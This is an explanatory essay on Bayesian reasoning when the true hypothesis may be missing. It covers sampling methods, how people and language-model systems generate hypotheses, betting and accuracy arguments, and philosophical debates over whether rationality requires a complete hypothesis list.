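Gelman and Shalizi observe that most statisticians don't believe any of the models they consider, so their real prior for the whole list is 0 and every posterior should be 0 too. Yet statisticians report posteriors such as 0.98, which must mean something other than the probability that the model is true.

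The philosopher Jan Sprenger reads these probabilities as conditional, so that a posterior of 0.98 is how confident someone should be in a hypothesis if they suppose the model is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn's silent reasoner treats her probabilities in much the same way. On this reading the statistician's 0.999998 is correct, because someone who learned that the coin's bias was either 0.4 or 0.6 should be that confident in 0.6. That is a reason to do the calculation carefully. But the statistician doesn't know that the bias is one of those two values, so the conditional probability doesn't tell her what to expect from the next toss.

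Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, interprets the probability of a hypothesis as how plausible it is that the hypothesis is the best of those under consideration, rather than that it is true. "Best" might mean closest to the truth or most useful for some purpose. Exactly one hypothesis has to be the best, so these probabilities should add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is false.

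His argument for this adapts one about accuracy. Ideally, a person would have credence 1 that the best hypothesis is the best and 0 for each of the others, and she should want to be as near to this ideal as possible. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and she has credence 0.7 that the first is best and 0.5 that the second is. If distance is the sum of the squared differences, she is 0.34 from the ideal if the first is best and 0.74 if the second is. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the distances would be 0.32 and 0.72, so she would be nearer the ideal whichever hypothesis was best.

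Vassend also argues that the likelihood is not always the right measure of evidence that a model is best. An engineer designing flood defences may want the model whose largest error is smallest, which may not be the model with the highest likelihood. She should then use a measure that suits her purpose. Vassend derives two rules for combining such a measure with the prior. One multiplies them, as Bayes' theorem does. The other adds them and then shifts the results until they sum to 1, setting any that would be negative to zero. The second rule can eliminate a hypothesis altogether, which may be sensible when the aim is to predict well rather than to find the truth.

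This interpretation gives the probabilities of false models a clear meaning, but ordinary updating then often gets them wrong. The statistician's two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so neither is the best. She doesn't know that, and could reasonably ask which is closer to the coin's real bias. The answer is 0.6 if the real bias is above one half and 0.4 if it is below. If she starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after 516 heads in 1,000 tosses the probability that the bias is above one half is about 84%, far below the 99.9998% she got by conditionalising on her two hypotheses. But to calculate the 84%, she had to use a larger hypothesis space, which does contain the truth.

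## Working with a sample of hypotheses

The statistician could include every bias from 0 to 1 because a simple formula gives the sum over all of them. Most large hypothesis spaces have no such formula. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) points out that six variables could cause one another in more than 3 million ways. Calculating the total probability of the evidence would require a prior and a likelihood for each one, so statisticians usually calculate them for a random sample of hypotheses instead.

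Ideally the reasoner would draw hypotheses in proportion to their posteriors, so that one with a posterior of 0.3 would make up about 30% of the sample. But she cannot calculate the posteriors without summing over every hypothesis, which she is trying to avoid, so she needs an indirect method.

### Weighting a random sample

In importance sampling, a reasoner draws hypotheses from a convenient distribution and weights them to correct for not drawing from the posterior. Each weight is proportional to the hypothesis's prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability of drawing it. If she draws from the prior, the prior cancels and the weight depends only on the likelihood.

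Suppose the statistician starts out thinking every bias is equally likely and draws five biases at random. She then sees a particular sequence of ten tosses with six heads.

| Bias drawn | Likelihood of the ten tosses | Weight after 6 heads in 10 | Weight after 650 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.000328 | 0.153 | practically 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.000894 | 0.417 | practically 0 |
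| 0.71 | 0.000906 | 0.422 | practically 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.000016 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

Her weighted forecast for the next toss is a 56.0% chance of heads. Summing over every possible bias gives 58.3%, so her five hypotheses give nearly the same forecast as infinitely many. The average of the five likelihoods, 0.000429, is also close to the true total probability of the evidence, 0.000433.

The last column shows how the method fails. After 650 heads in 1,000 tosses, the full posterior puts about 99% of its probability on biases between 0.61 and 0.69, but none of her five draws is in that range. Nearly all the weight goes to 0.71, the best fit of the five, so she forecasts 71% when she should forecast 65%. Her estimate of the total probability of the evidence is about 860 times too low. The weights still add up to 1, because she divides by their sum, so they don't show how badly all five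 hypotheses fit. The only sign of this is that a single draw has almost all the weight.

A hundred draws would usually be enough for this problem. But if each hypothesis had five unknown quantities, covering them all as finely would take about 10 billion draws. She could concentrate her draws near 0.65 after looking at the data, but that requires some idea of where the good hypotheses are.

A particle filter applies the same method to data that arrive one at a time. It keeps a fixed number of hypotheses, called particles, and reweights them after each observation. Occasionally it drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. With the five biases above, it would end up with five copies of 0.71. The usual fix is to let each copy take random steps to nearby hypotheses, which is a form of Markov chain search.

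### Searching step by step

Markov chain search examines one hypothesis at a time. Its best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, works as follows when a step between hypotheses is as likely to be proposed as its reverse.

1. Start at any hypothesis.
2. Pick another at random, usually a similar one, and compare their priors times likelihoods.
3. If the new hypothesis has the higher product, move to it. If it has the lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products.
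4. Record the current hypothesis and go back to step 2.

In the rash example, disease A was 20 times as probable as disease B. A search that considers moving between them always accepts a move from B to A, but accepts a move from A to B only one time in 20. In the long run it therefore spends 20 times as long on A. The search does not need the denominator of Bayes' theorem, because each step uses only a ratio like Salmon's.

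This search does not need a list of hypotheses in advance, since each step can build a new one by altering the current one, for example by adding a second disease. But it can never visit the catch-all, because the catch-all has no likelihood to compare. The share of time the search spends on a hypothesis therefore measures that hypothesis's probability only among those that the steps can reach. The result of a short search also depends on where it started. From 0.71, the statistician's search would soon reach biases near 0.65, but a search may take a very long time to reach the best hypothesis if poor ones surround it.

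### When one sample is enough

People's judgements often match Bayesian predictions on average but not individually. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. The group's answers agreed almost perfectly with an average over all possible rules, weighted by their posteriors. But each person seemed to apply only one or a few rules to the seven objects, and the share of people using each rule was roughly proportional to its posterior. The same pattern appears when people guess a cake's total baking time after learning that it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their median answer is close to the Bayesian one, and their answers are spread out like draws from the posterior.

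Some psychologists took this as evidence against Bayesian accounts of the mind, since one or two samples are a poor approximation to a posterior. Vul and colleagues reply that a poor approximation may be good enough for choosing what to do. They consider a choice between two actions, one of which is right. The reasoner draws some samples from the posterior and takes the action that would be right under most of them.

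Suppose the better action's probability of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Acting takes ten seconds, and each sample takes one second. The reasoner earns a dollar for each right choice and loses nothing for a wrong one.

| Samples per choice | Choices that are right | Choices made in 1,000 seconds | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 91 | 61 |
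| 3 | 70% | 77 | 54 |
| 11 | 73.1% | 48 | 35 |

Even with unlimited samples, only 75% of the choices would be right, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues find that if a mistake loses as much as a success gains, taking one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

Their theory implies that people should sample more when more is at stake. To test this, they reanalysed 25 experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the more frequent outcome, and found that it rose with the amount of money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). This is fairly good evidence that people adjust their effort, but weaker evidence that they sample, since paying more attention would also make people choose more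 consistently.

The calculation assumes that people can draw samples from the true posterior, so it does not explain how they find good hypotheses. A small sample is also much less useful for noticing unlikely dangers. A disease with a posterior probability of 5% will be missing from 86% of samples of three hypotheses. A doctor who considers three possibilities may therefore overlook the disease most likely to kill the patient, even while usually choosing the right treatment.

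### Biases from short searches

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose that people search for hypotheses like a Markov chain that stops early. They use this to explain why naming examples of a category changes how probable the category seems, as in Sloman's finding that naming unusual natural causes of death makes death from natural causes seem less probable.

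In their account, the search starts at an example mentioned in the question. Suppose a patient has fever, nausea and fatigue, and someone asks how likely a gastrointestinal disease is. If the question mentions food poisoning, which explains the symptoms well, the search starts at a good hypothesis and rejects most moves away from it. It therefore stays among gastrointestinal diseases for a long time, and the person gives the category a high probability. If the question mentions stomach cancer, which explains the symptoms poorly, almost any move is an improvement. The search soon moves elsewhere, often to respiratory diseases, and the person gives the category a low probability. Importance sampling cannot easily explain this drop, because mentioning any gastrointestinal disease adds it to the sample, which can only raise the category's estimated probability.

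In the experiments, people learned that a scene contained one object, such as a pillow, and estimated the probability that it also contained an object from some group. One version asked about any object starting with A. Another first gave typical examples ("an armchair, an apple, an alarm clock"), and a third gave unusual ones, such as an arch or an airplane.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of typical examples | Effect of unusual examples | Samples in the best-fitting model |
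|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds to answer | 59 | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 230 |
| Same examples, different visible object | 180 | No clear effect | Lowered estimates | 230 |
| 5 seconds to answer | 62 | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 170 |
| Remembering three digits while answering | 69 | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 110 |

In the second experiment, the same example could be typical or unusual depending on the visible object. A crosswalk is typical with a road but unusual with a sink. Estimates changed accordingly, so the effect depends on how well an example fits the evidence and not just on how familiar it is.

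The prediction that shorter searches would increase the biases was only partly right. Remembering digits strengthened the effect of unusual examples but did not clearly strengthen that of typical ones. Among people with five seconds to answer, faster responses showed a larger effect of typical examples but not of unusual ones. The drop from 230 samples to 110 is also hard to interpret, because the best-fitting model changed its assumption about the number of hidden objects from six to two. The figure of 230 is far more than Vul's one or a few samples, although Dasgupta and colleagues note that a search often records the same hypothesis many times.

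Their model also explains why people give a hypothesis a lower probability when they think of it themselves than when someone else suggests it. Someone who searches for a good hypothesis considers several alternatives before finding it, while someone who is given it may never consider any others. A doctor should therefore be wary of a diagnosis in a referral letter, since she may consider fewer alternatives than if she had worked it out herself.

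### Where the hypotheses come from

Participants in those experiments already knew what an armchair was and only had to think of one. Dasgupta and colleagues begin with the harder case of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who tried to fit circles and several other shapes to the planets' motion before he arrived at ellipses. To handle such cases, they assume in their model that people build new hypotheses from familiar parts.

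*Grounding compositional hypothesis generation in specific instances* (2018) tests whether people build hypotheses before or after looking at examples. Its task is based on Zendo, a game in which players try to work out a secret rule from arrangements of pieces. One model generates rules at random from a set of basic concepts and then checks them against the arrangements. The other starts from an arrangement that obeys the secret rule and builds rules that describe it. If the arrangement includes a blue piece, the model might generate the rule "at least one piece is blue". The second model matched people's answers better. It also needed less calculation because it doesn't generate rules that the example already excludes.

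Both models start with concepts such as "blue". Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayesian updating cannot explain where such concepts come from. In an example she takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green than that it is blue or violet. Jeffrey's extension of Bayes' rule can handle evidence this vague, but it assumes that the person already has the concepts of green, blue and violet.

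Wu's main example is causation. David Hume thought that the idea of one event making another happen comes from a feeling. After people see one event follow another many times, they feel their minds pass from the first to the second, and the idea of a necessary connection is a copy of that feeling. A Bayesian model can describe how someone's expectation of the second event grows, but it leaves out this source of the idea. Models that learn at several levels, like that of Henderson and colleagues, have the same problem. They can learn that objects in the same category tend to have the same shape, but somebody has to supply the notions of object, category and shape.

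Wu's narrower claim is right. Conditionalisation changes the probabilities of hypotheses that a person can already represent, so something else must explain how she came to represent them. This claim doesn't depend on Hume's theory of where the idea of causation comes from, which is disputed. Some psychologists think that people are born with general knowledge about causes.

It is less clear how much this limits a reasoner who builds hypotheses from parts. Solomonoff's programs use only 0s and 1s, so even a very small vocabulary can express a correct theory of light and gases. The difficulty for physicists in 1831 was practical, because they would have taken far too long to reach atomic physics by searching through combinations of familiar ideas, and they might not have recognised the theory if they had found it.

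### Asking a language model for hypotheses

Researchers have recently started using large language models to propose hypotheses and Bayes' theorem to do some or all of the evaluation. These models are trained on so much scientific writing that their suggestions are much better than random combinations.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a program that learns scientific laws from experiments.

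1. The program fits a set of candidate models to the data and gives each a posterior.
2. It chooses an experiment about whose result the leading models disagree, and runs it.
3. It checks how well the best model predicts the results. If the error is too large, it sends the data, and where possible the current models and their errors, to a language model and asks for new candidates.
4. It scores the new candidates on all the data so far, recalculates the posteriors and drops the least probable models.

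The new models get full credit for fitting old data, which is risky when someone has designed them to fit it. The program reduces the risk by penalising models with more adjustable parameters and by running further experiments, which tend to expose a model that fits only the old data.

Murphy tested the program on simulated chemical reactions. The task was to find the formula relating a reaction's speed to seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. The program started with three measurements and could make 22 more. In one run, poor predictions after the 6th and 15th experiments triggered requests for new models, and one from the second batch became the leading model and reduced the error sharply. The program needed fewer experiments than its rivals to reach the same accuracy. For a reaction that combined three mechanisms, its typical error after 15 experiments was 0.033, compared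 with 0.75 for a rival that searches for formulas by trial and error. But it failed to find the right formula for a reaction whose speed rises as a power of the concentration. It chose a formula in which the speed levels off, with an error of 0.115, compared with 0.018 for the rival.

The program also did better than its rivals at predicting blood sugar in 30 simulated patients with diabetes. On simulated nerve cells, which behave partly at random, a good list of hypotheses was of little use when the likelihoods were wrong. In one kind of cell, the error was 0.38 for models that allowed for the randomness, with likelihoods estimated by a particle filter, and 7.41 for models that ignored it, although the program drew on the same proposals and experiments in both cases.

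*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a system that leaves more to the language model. The model proposes four hypotheses at a time and chooses one to add to a tree that records which results support or conflict with each hypothesis. It then reads the record and assigns probabilities to the hypotheses without using Bayes' theorem. The probabilities add up to 1 over the current candidates, as in Wenmackers and Romeijn's silent version. The system gives no probability to a catch-all, but it keeps a list of unexplained results and unexplored ideas for use in later proposals.

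Yu and colleagues tested it with three language models on tasks including NewtonBench, where the goal is to find altered versions of physical laws, and a set of chemical reactions like Murphy's. The table shows the percentage of laws that each method found.

| Language model | Altered physics, best rival method | Altered physics, EpiCompass | Reactions, best rival method | Reactions, EpiCompass |
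|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 53.7 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 44.2 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67.0 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 85.2 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from better evaluation. In 243 runs on the altered physics, the share in which the language model kept a belief despite noticing evidence against it fell from 15.7% with a simple agent to 9.5% with EpiCompass. The share in which it considered too narrow a range of hypotheses fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Raising the number of proposals from one or two to four increased accuracy on the reactions from 74.1% to 79.0%, but raising it to 16 made little further difference. A language model asked for more hypotheses may mostly produce variations on its earlier ones.

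The third system, BALAR (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox 2026), asks people questions to find out what they need. A patient might report headaches without saying how severe they are or what brings them on. A language model lists the unknown factors, the values each could take and some possible questions. It also labels each value and answer as likely, neutral or unlikely. The program turns these labels into numbers, picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most, and updates by Bayes' theorem.

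If the remaining questions seem unable to settle the matter in the time left, BALAR asks the language model for another factor and new questions about it. It treats the new factor as independent of the old ones, so adding it doesn't change their probabilities, as reverse Bayesianism requires. On 140 medical cases, one configuration got 67.9% right with this step and 58.6% without it, which is good evidence that the first list of factors was often too short. The best configuration got 73.6%, while a language model that saw the patient's full record got 83.6%. Echarghaoui and colleagues report gains of 14.6% to 38.5% over the best rival methods on three sets of problems, but these figures use the settings that worked best on the same problems. With settings chosen on separate cases, BALAR beat the strongest rival in four of six comparisons.

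BALAR widens its hypothesis space when its uncertainty is too high, whereas Murphy's program does so when its predictions are too inaccurate. This makes BALAR more vulnerable to a misleading list of hypotheses. The statistician who was almost sure of a 60% bias after 516 heads had too little uncertainty left to prompt a wider search, but a predictive check would have shown that her list was missing something.

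These tests provide little evidence about unconceived alternatives in Stanford's sense. Enzyme reactions and diabetes are in textbooks, so the language model could often propose a mechanism that people had already thought of. The altered laws of physics are a somewhat better test, although they are variations on known laws.

### Training a network to give the average

In 2021 Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks, neural networks that learn to output the Bayesian average without calculating a sum or searching for hypotheses when the data arrive.

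1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior and use it to generate a dataset.
2. Hide one observation and have the network predict it from the rest.
3. Penalise the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden observation, and adjust it to reduce the penalty.
4. Repeat with a very large number of datasets.

Suppose the training datasets come from coins with every possible bias. Among the coins that show six heads in ten tosses, the next toss is heads 7 times in 12. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is therefore 7/12, or 58.3%, the same result as summing over all biases. The network can learn to make this forecast without representing the individual biases.

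The calculation now happens during training, and the problem of missing hypotheses arises there too. A network trained only on coin flips will respond to a sequence that endlessly repeats six zeros and a one as if it came from a coin that lands heads a seventh of the time. Someone who expects such patterns has to include them in the training data. On sequences unlike those it was trained on, the network's output may not resemble a Bayesian average.

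Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study when a learner should spend resources to consider more hypotheses. Their learner sees positions numbered 1 to 16, each labeled 0 or 1, and noise flips 8% of the labels. The learner assumes that labels change from 0 to 1 at some threshold, but in some runs the true labels return to 0 above an upper limit, so the 1s form an interval. After a surprising label, the learner can do nothing, record an exception for that position, wait for more evidence, or spend resources to include intervals in its calculations.

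In one example, a threshold at 4 fits everything except two labels at position 15. The exact posterior is 0.71 for an interval and 0.21 for an exception, but these probabilities alone don't determine whether the learner should add intervals to the hypotheses it considers. Suppose 30 rounds remain and adding intervals takes 4 points off its score. If the next position is 16, where the two explanations disagree, the learner should wait for the label before deciding. If the next position is 2, where they agree, the label wouldn't help it choose between them, so it should add intervals at once.

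Expanding is better than recording exceptions when it uses fewer extra points than it would save. The points saved are the number of positions that the interval covers and the exceptions don't, times the points lost at each per round, times the rounds left. For example, losing 0.05 points per round at each of three such positions would add up to 4.5 points over 30 rounds. A learner may therefore be right to keep using hypotheses that are probably false, if it has few predictions left to make or better ones would use too many points.

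Small networks that Li and colleagues trained on this task learned to make the choice almost optimally, but language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. Their predictions shifted towards the interval, while their decisions about expanding stayed the same. When told how much they would gain, three models that reasoned at length weighed the gain against the price of expanding and the remaining rounds in the right proportions. Much larger models might do better. The task is easier than the scientist's problem in one respect, since the designers had already written the interval hypotheses and the learner only had to decide whether to use them.

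### Guarding against the worst plausible hypothesis

A sample that predicts well on average can still leave out the hypothesis on which an action is dangerous. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed that an AI system should look for the most alarming hypothesis that remains plausible, and refuse an action if harm is too likely under that hypothesis. They rely on a theorem that, with a probability of at least 95%, the posterior of the true hypothesis never drops below 5% of its prior, however much evidence arrives. If the truth has a prior of at least 0.01, the system can therefore consider every hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0005 or more, of which there can be at most 2,000, and take the highest risk that any of them implies. With 95% probability, the real risk is no higher than that. The proposal assumes that the truth has a prior above zero, and setting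 the threshold requires a lower bound on that prior. If the truth is missing from the hypothesis space, the risk bound is not guaranteed. The system also has to find the worst plausible hypothesis, and a short search might miss it.

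## Whether rationality requires considering every hypothesis

Someone who omits the true hypothesis can end up confident and wrong, as the statistician did with her two biased coins, but this does not show that she was irrational. A detective who has never heard of the culprit can reason well from what he knows and still suspect the wrong person. The main arguments for Bayesian reasoning are about bets and accuracy, so if rationality requires a complete list of hypotheses, those arguments are the natural place to look for the requirement.

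### What the betting argument covers

The argument from Dutch books has the following steps.

1. A person's confidence in a statement fixes the price at which she thinks a bet on it is fair.
2. If her prices break the rules of probability, someone can combine bets at those prices so that she loses whatever happens.
3. If her prices obey the rules, no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose.
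4. A rational person therefore obeys the rules.

The third step is a theorem that John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the argument would be worthless without this theorem, because obeying the rules would then give no protection against a Dutch book.

The Dutch book argument uses only bets on statements for which the person already has a price. A doctor who has never thought of disease C has no price for it, so the argument gives her no reason to add it. Suppose she is 50% confident in disease A and 50% in disease B. A colleague who knows about C sells her two tickets for $50 each, one that pays $100 if the patient has A and one that pays $100 if he has B. She breaks even if the patient has A or B and loses $100 if he has C. She can't gain and might lose, but this is not a Dutch book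 because the loss isn't certain.

In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard, which rules out any set of bets that a person might lose and cannot win. To meet it, she must give some probability to every possibility she recognises, so the standard provides a betting argument for Cromwell's rule. But the doctor doesn't recognise C as a possibility, and as far as she can tell, the two tickets are certain to break even. Her colleague profits by knowing more than she does, and people who lose money to better-informed opponents are not usually irrational. The friend who made $8 from the cinema-goer by mentioning dramas profited in the same way.

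The argument has other weaknesses. Glymour (1980) points out in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that people can refuse to bet, and that nobody will offer them an acceptable bet on many of the things they have opinions about. A bet that some unconceived theory is true would be especially hard to arrange, since nobody could say what would settle it.

### What the accuracy argument covers

Philosophers who think betting is irrelevant often argue from accuracy instead. They score a person's confidence in a statement by its distance from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. A common penalty is the sum of the squared distances. The woman who was 75% confident in a statement and 30% confident in its denial would have a penalty of 0.1525 if the statement is true and 1.0525 if it is false. With 72.5% and 27.5%, her penalty would be about 0.1513 or 1.0513. She would be slightly more accurate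 either way, so her original numbers were a bad choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem, which assumes a suitable penalty for inaccuracy and a fixed agenda, the set of statements about which a person has opinions. If the numbers she assigns to those statements break the rules of probability, some other set of numbers on the same agenda is more accurate however things turn out. If they follow the rules, no alternative on that agenda is at least as accurate in every case and better in some. A doctor who has considered an unrecognised disease and given it a probability of exactly zero therefore passes this test too.

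Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many hypotheses a person should consider, because comparing agendas of different sizes requires deciding how much an additional opinion should count. If penalties for inaccuracy are added up, a person with no opinions has a perfect score. If each opinion instead scores 0.25 minus its penalty, a 50% guess scores zero. A person who is 60% confident in each of 1,000 truths then scores 90, while one who is 99% confident in each of 100 truths scores only about 25. Averaging reverses this ranking, but it also lets people improve their scores by forgetting hard questions.

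Arguments for conditionalisation have a similar limit. They concern a person who plans in advance how to respond to whatever she might learn. Any plan other than conditionalising exposes her to a sure loss or, in the expected-accuracy version that Carr describes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, does worse by her own estimate. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that the betting version relies on substantial assumptions about which evidence she might acquire. The usual assumption is that she has a complete list of things she might learn and will learn exactly one of them. The inspector who suddenly thought of contaminated strips had no such list.

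The philosopher of science John Norton makes a more radical objection in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021). He holds that every proof that beliefs must be probabilities is circular, because the premises of a valid proof are at least as strong as its conclusion. That is also true of proofs in geometry, whose premises are often easier to accept than their conclusions. His complaint about accuracy is better. The book's chapter summaries call the choice of penalty an unjustified fine-tuning. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, the woman's two possible penalties add up to 2 whatever numbers she chooses. She can't reduce one without increasing the other, so the accuracy argument against her fails.

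Defenders reply that plain distance is a bad measure, because it would lead someone who is 60% sure of a statement to prefer being 100% sure. They accept only penalties under which anyone whose degrees of belief are probabilities expects those degrees of belief to do best. This condition is plausible, but it already favors probabilities.

### Completeness as an ideal

Some Bayesians hold that a complete list of hypotheses is the right standard, even though people fall short of it. Nobody checks all her beliefs for consistency, but a hidden contradiction among them is still a flaw, and a missing hypothesis might be one too. The strongest argument for this position is that leaving out a hypothesis has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero, which nobody who noticed would defend. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, wrote in 1995 that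 anyone willing to entertain models outside her list "needs to take them into account" by enlarging it.

That is a good reason to add a hypothesis she can already state. But not even a perfect reasoner could give every possible hypothesis a prior above zero. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2011), Norton considers an endless series of observations, each with two possible results. Every infinite pattern of results is a separate hypothesis. At most ten of these can have priors of 0.1 or more, at most 100 can have priors of 0.01 or more, and so on, so all the patterns with priors above zero fit on one numbered list. By Cantor's proof, no such list contains every infinite pattern, so nearly all of them have a prior of zero. The reasoner can still give some probability to every finite run of results, but she will never become confident in a law whose prior was zero.

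A defender can settle for a smaller ideal, such as including every hypothesis that a computer could calculate, as Solomonoff's average does. But no computer can calculate that average. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), the AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a related reason why a real reasoner can't reach such an ideal. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete and detailed model of it. A perfect model would also have to include the agent and its model.

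Demski and Garrabrant call the assumption that the true world is on the agent's list "realizability". Without it, they write, the agent may swing endlessly, as the statistician does, its probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, and it may misjudge averages and causes even if its predictions are good. The dominance inequality still ensures that the agent predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but the known guarantees about the quality of its actions require the true world to be on the list.

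These arguments do not refute the ideal of considering every hypothesis, since people can't have perfectly consistent beliefs either, and consistency is still worth aiming at. But they weaken the analogy with consistency, because a perfect reasoner could at least achieve consistency.

### Probabilities within one inquiry

Shimony and Lindley avoided the impossible standard by treating probabilities as relative to a particular investigation. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is one of the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, similarly called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect a person to plan her whole life at once, allowing for every possible state of the world. He expected people to use the theory in "small worlds", simplified situations with only a few possibilities.

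The main argument for this position is that it claims no more than the betting and accuracy arguments establish, which is that a person's probabilities should be coherent over whatever propositions she considers. The position also describes how people use the theory. A doctor who calculates the probability of disease A relative to the diseases she is considering has done something useful, even if she can't say how probable A is when diseases she hasn't considered are included.

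The difficulty is that people have to choose between inquiries. The doctor who knew only diseases A and B was 95% sure of A after the rash. Suppose a second doctor also knows of a rare disease, C, that always causes the rash. She gives C a prior of 0.01 and the others 0.495 each, and calculates a 49% probability for each of A and C after the rash. Each calculation is correct for its own list of diseases. But a patient who hears both should not treat them as equally good, and the reason is not part of either calculation.

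Shimony's rule is that every seriously proposed hypothesis deserves a probability clearly above zero. By that standard, the first doctor was not at fault while she had never heard of C, but she must reconsider once a competent colleague mentions it. This seems to be the most defensible form of the requirement, because a person can meet it and it doesn't imply that Darwin was irrational for failing to think of modern genetics. But it depends on what counts as a serious proposal, and on scientific communities that produce and circulate such proposals, which was the subject of Stanford's dispute with Godfrey-Smith.

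### Scientific reasoning without a complete list

Other critics think the requirement comes from using the wrong theory. Glymour observes that Copernicus, Kepler, Newton and Einstein did not give probabilistic arguments for their theories. Bayesians can describe the arguments they did give by assigning suitable degrees of belief afterwards, but Glymour thinks such descriptions explain very little. He says Bayesians offer "a theory of personal learning", whereas a scientific argument is supposed to persuade anyone who accepts its premises, whatever they believed before.

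Glymour's alternative is to use some parts of a theory, together with the evidence, to derive instances of other parts. Newton's argument for gravity fits this pattern. From the Moon's orbit and his laws of motion, he could calculate that the Moon accelerates towards the Earth about 3,600 times less than a falling stone does. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is, and 60 squared is 3,600. The observations therefore provide an instance of the law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the calculation doesn't require a list of rival theories.

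The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz's reply, *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, argued that Glymour was more of a Bayesian than many who called themselves Bayesians. This is partly right. The agreement between the Moon and the stone is impressive because it would be a remarkable coincidence if gravity worked differently, and judging how remarkable requires estimating how probable the evidence is if the theory is false. Newton's calculation still leaves the catch-all in place, but it makes the catch-all's likelihood easier to judge.

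Norton thinks that no rule of inductive reasoning applies everywhere, and that facts about a subject determine which inferences are good. For example, a chemist who has measured the melting point of a few samples of bismuth can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element are generally uniform. Norton calls Bayesian analysis "a wonderful instrument" where the facts support it, as when quantum mechanics supplies the chance that an atom will decay, but he thinks it produces nonsense elsewhere.

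One of Norton's examples is Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is something rather than nothing. Only one possible world is empty and infinitely many contain something, so someone who spreads probability evenly over all of them concludes that the probability of there being nothing is zero. Norton objects that no fact justifies spreading probability over possible worlds. His example is a warning to anyone who hopes to solve the problem of missing hypotheses by including every hypothesis, because even a complete list gives no reason to choose particular priors.

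Under Norton's theory, a scientist can still go wrong by overlooking a possibility. Sulphur, for example, has more than one crystal form, and the forms melt at slightly different temperatures. A chemist who had never thought of this would generalise from a few samples of one form and be wrong. She would have relied on a false assumption about elements instead of an incomplete list of hypotheses, but either way the mistake would come from failing to consider a possibility.

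Gelman and Shalizi accept Bayesian calculations but reject the idea that they are the whole of scientific reasoning. They compare a Bayesian model to an employee whom the scientist must supervise, because the model assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true and the scientist knows that this is false. For the model, the truth must "be always already partially believed before it can become known". They say that adding every model compatible with a scientist's prior knowledge would produce "a mess we simply could not work with".

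Gelman's work on American electoral districts followed the same steps as his group's study of income and voting. He and a colleague began with the usual model, in which redrawing district boundaries shifts the result by the same amount everywhere. They had no alternative in mind until a graph of the model against the data suggested one. With the new model, they found that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards whichever party already had the advantage.

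This is good evidence that people can discover a missing hypothesis without first giving it a probability. It is less clear that Gelman's method of checking models is a complete alternative theory. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his philosophy underdeveloped. His philosophy offers no general rule for how confident to be in a model that has passed its checks, which a doctor needs to judge when deciding on treatment.

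### Whether a longer list is a better one

Even if nobody can reach the ideal, people might benefit from getting closer to it. Julia Staffel defends a similar claim about the rules of probability in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She argues that people who can't be perfectly coherent still gain by being less incoherent, provided they approach the ideal in the right way.

If the woman who is 75% confident in a statement and 30% confident in its negation bets at those prices, she can lose $5 for certain. Moving halfway toward 72.5% and 27.5% cuts the loss to $2.50 and makes her more accurate whether the statement is true or false. But how she moves toward coherence matters as well as how close she gets. If she only lowers 75% to 70%, she becomes perfectly coherent, but her penalty for inaccuracy rises from 0.1525 to 0.18 if the statement is true.

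Nothing similar holds for adding hypotheses. Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times. Ann considers two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time, with equal priors. The likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.729, so her forecast for another head is 0.84. Beth also considers the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, and gives each of the three a prior of 1/3. Her forecast is 0.93. The true chance is 0.5, so the extra hypothesis made Beth's forecast less accurate than Ann's, even though both of them considered the true hypothesis.

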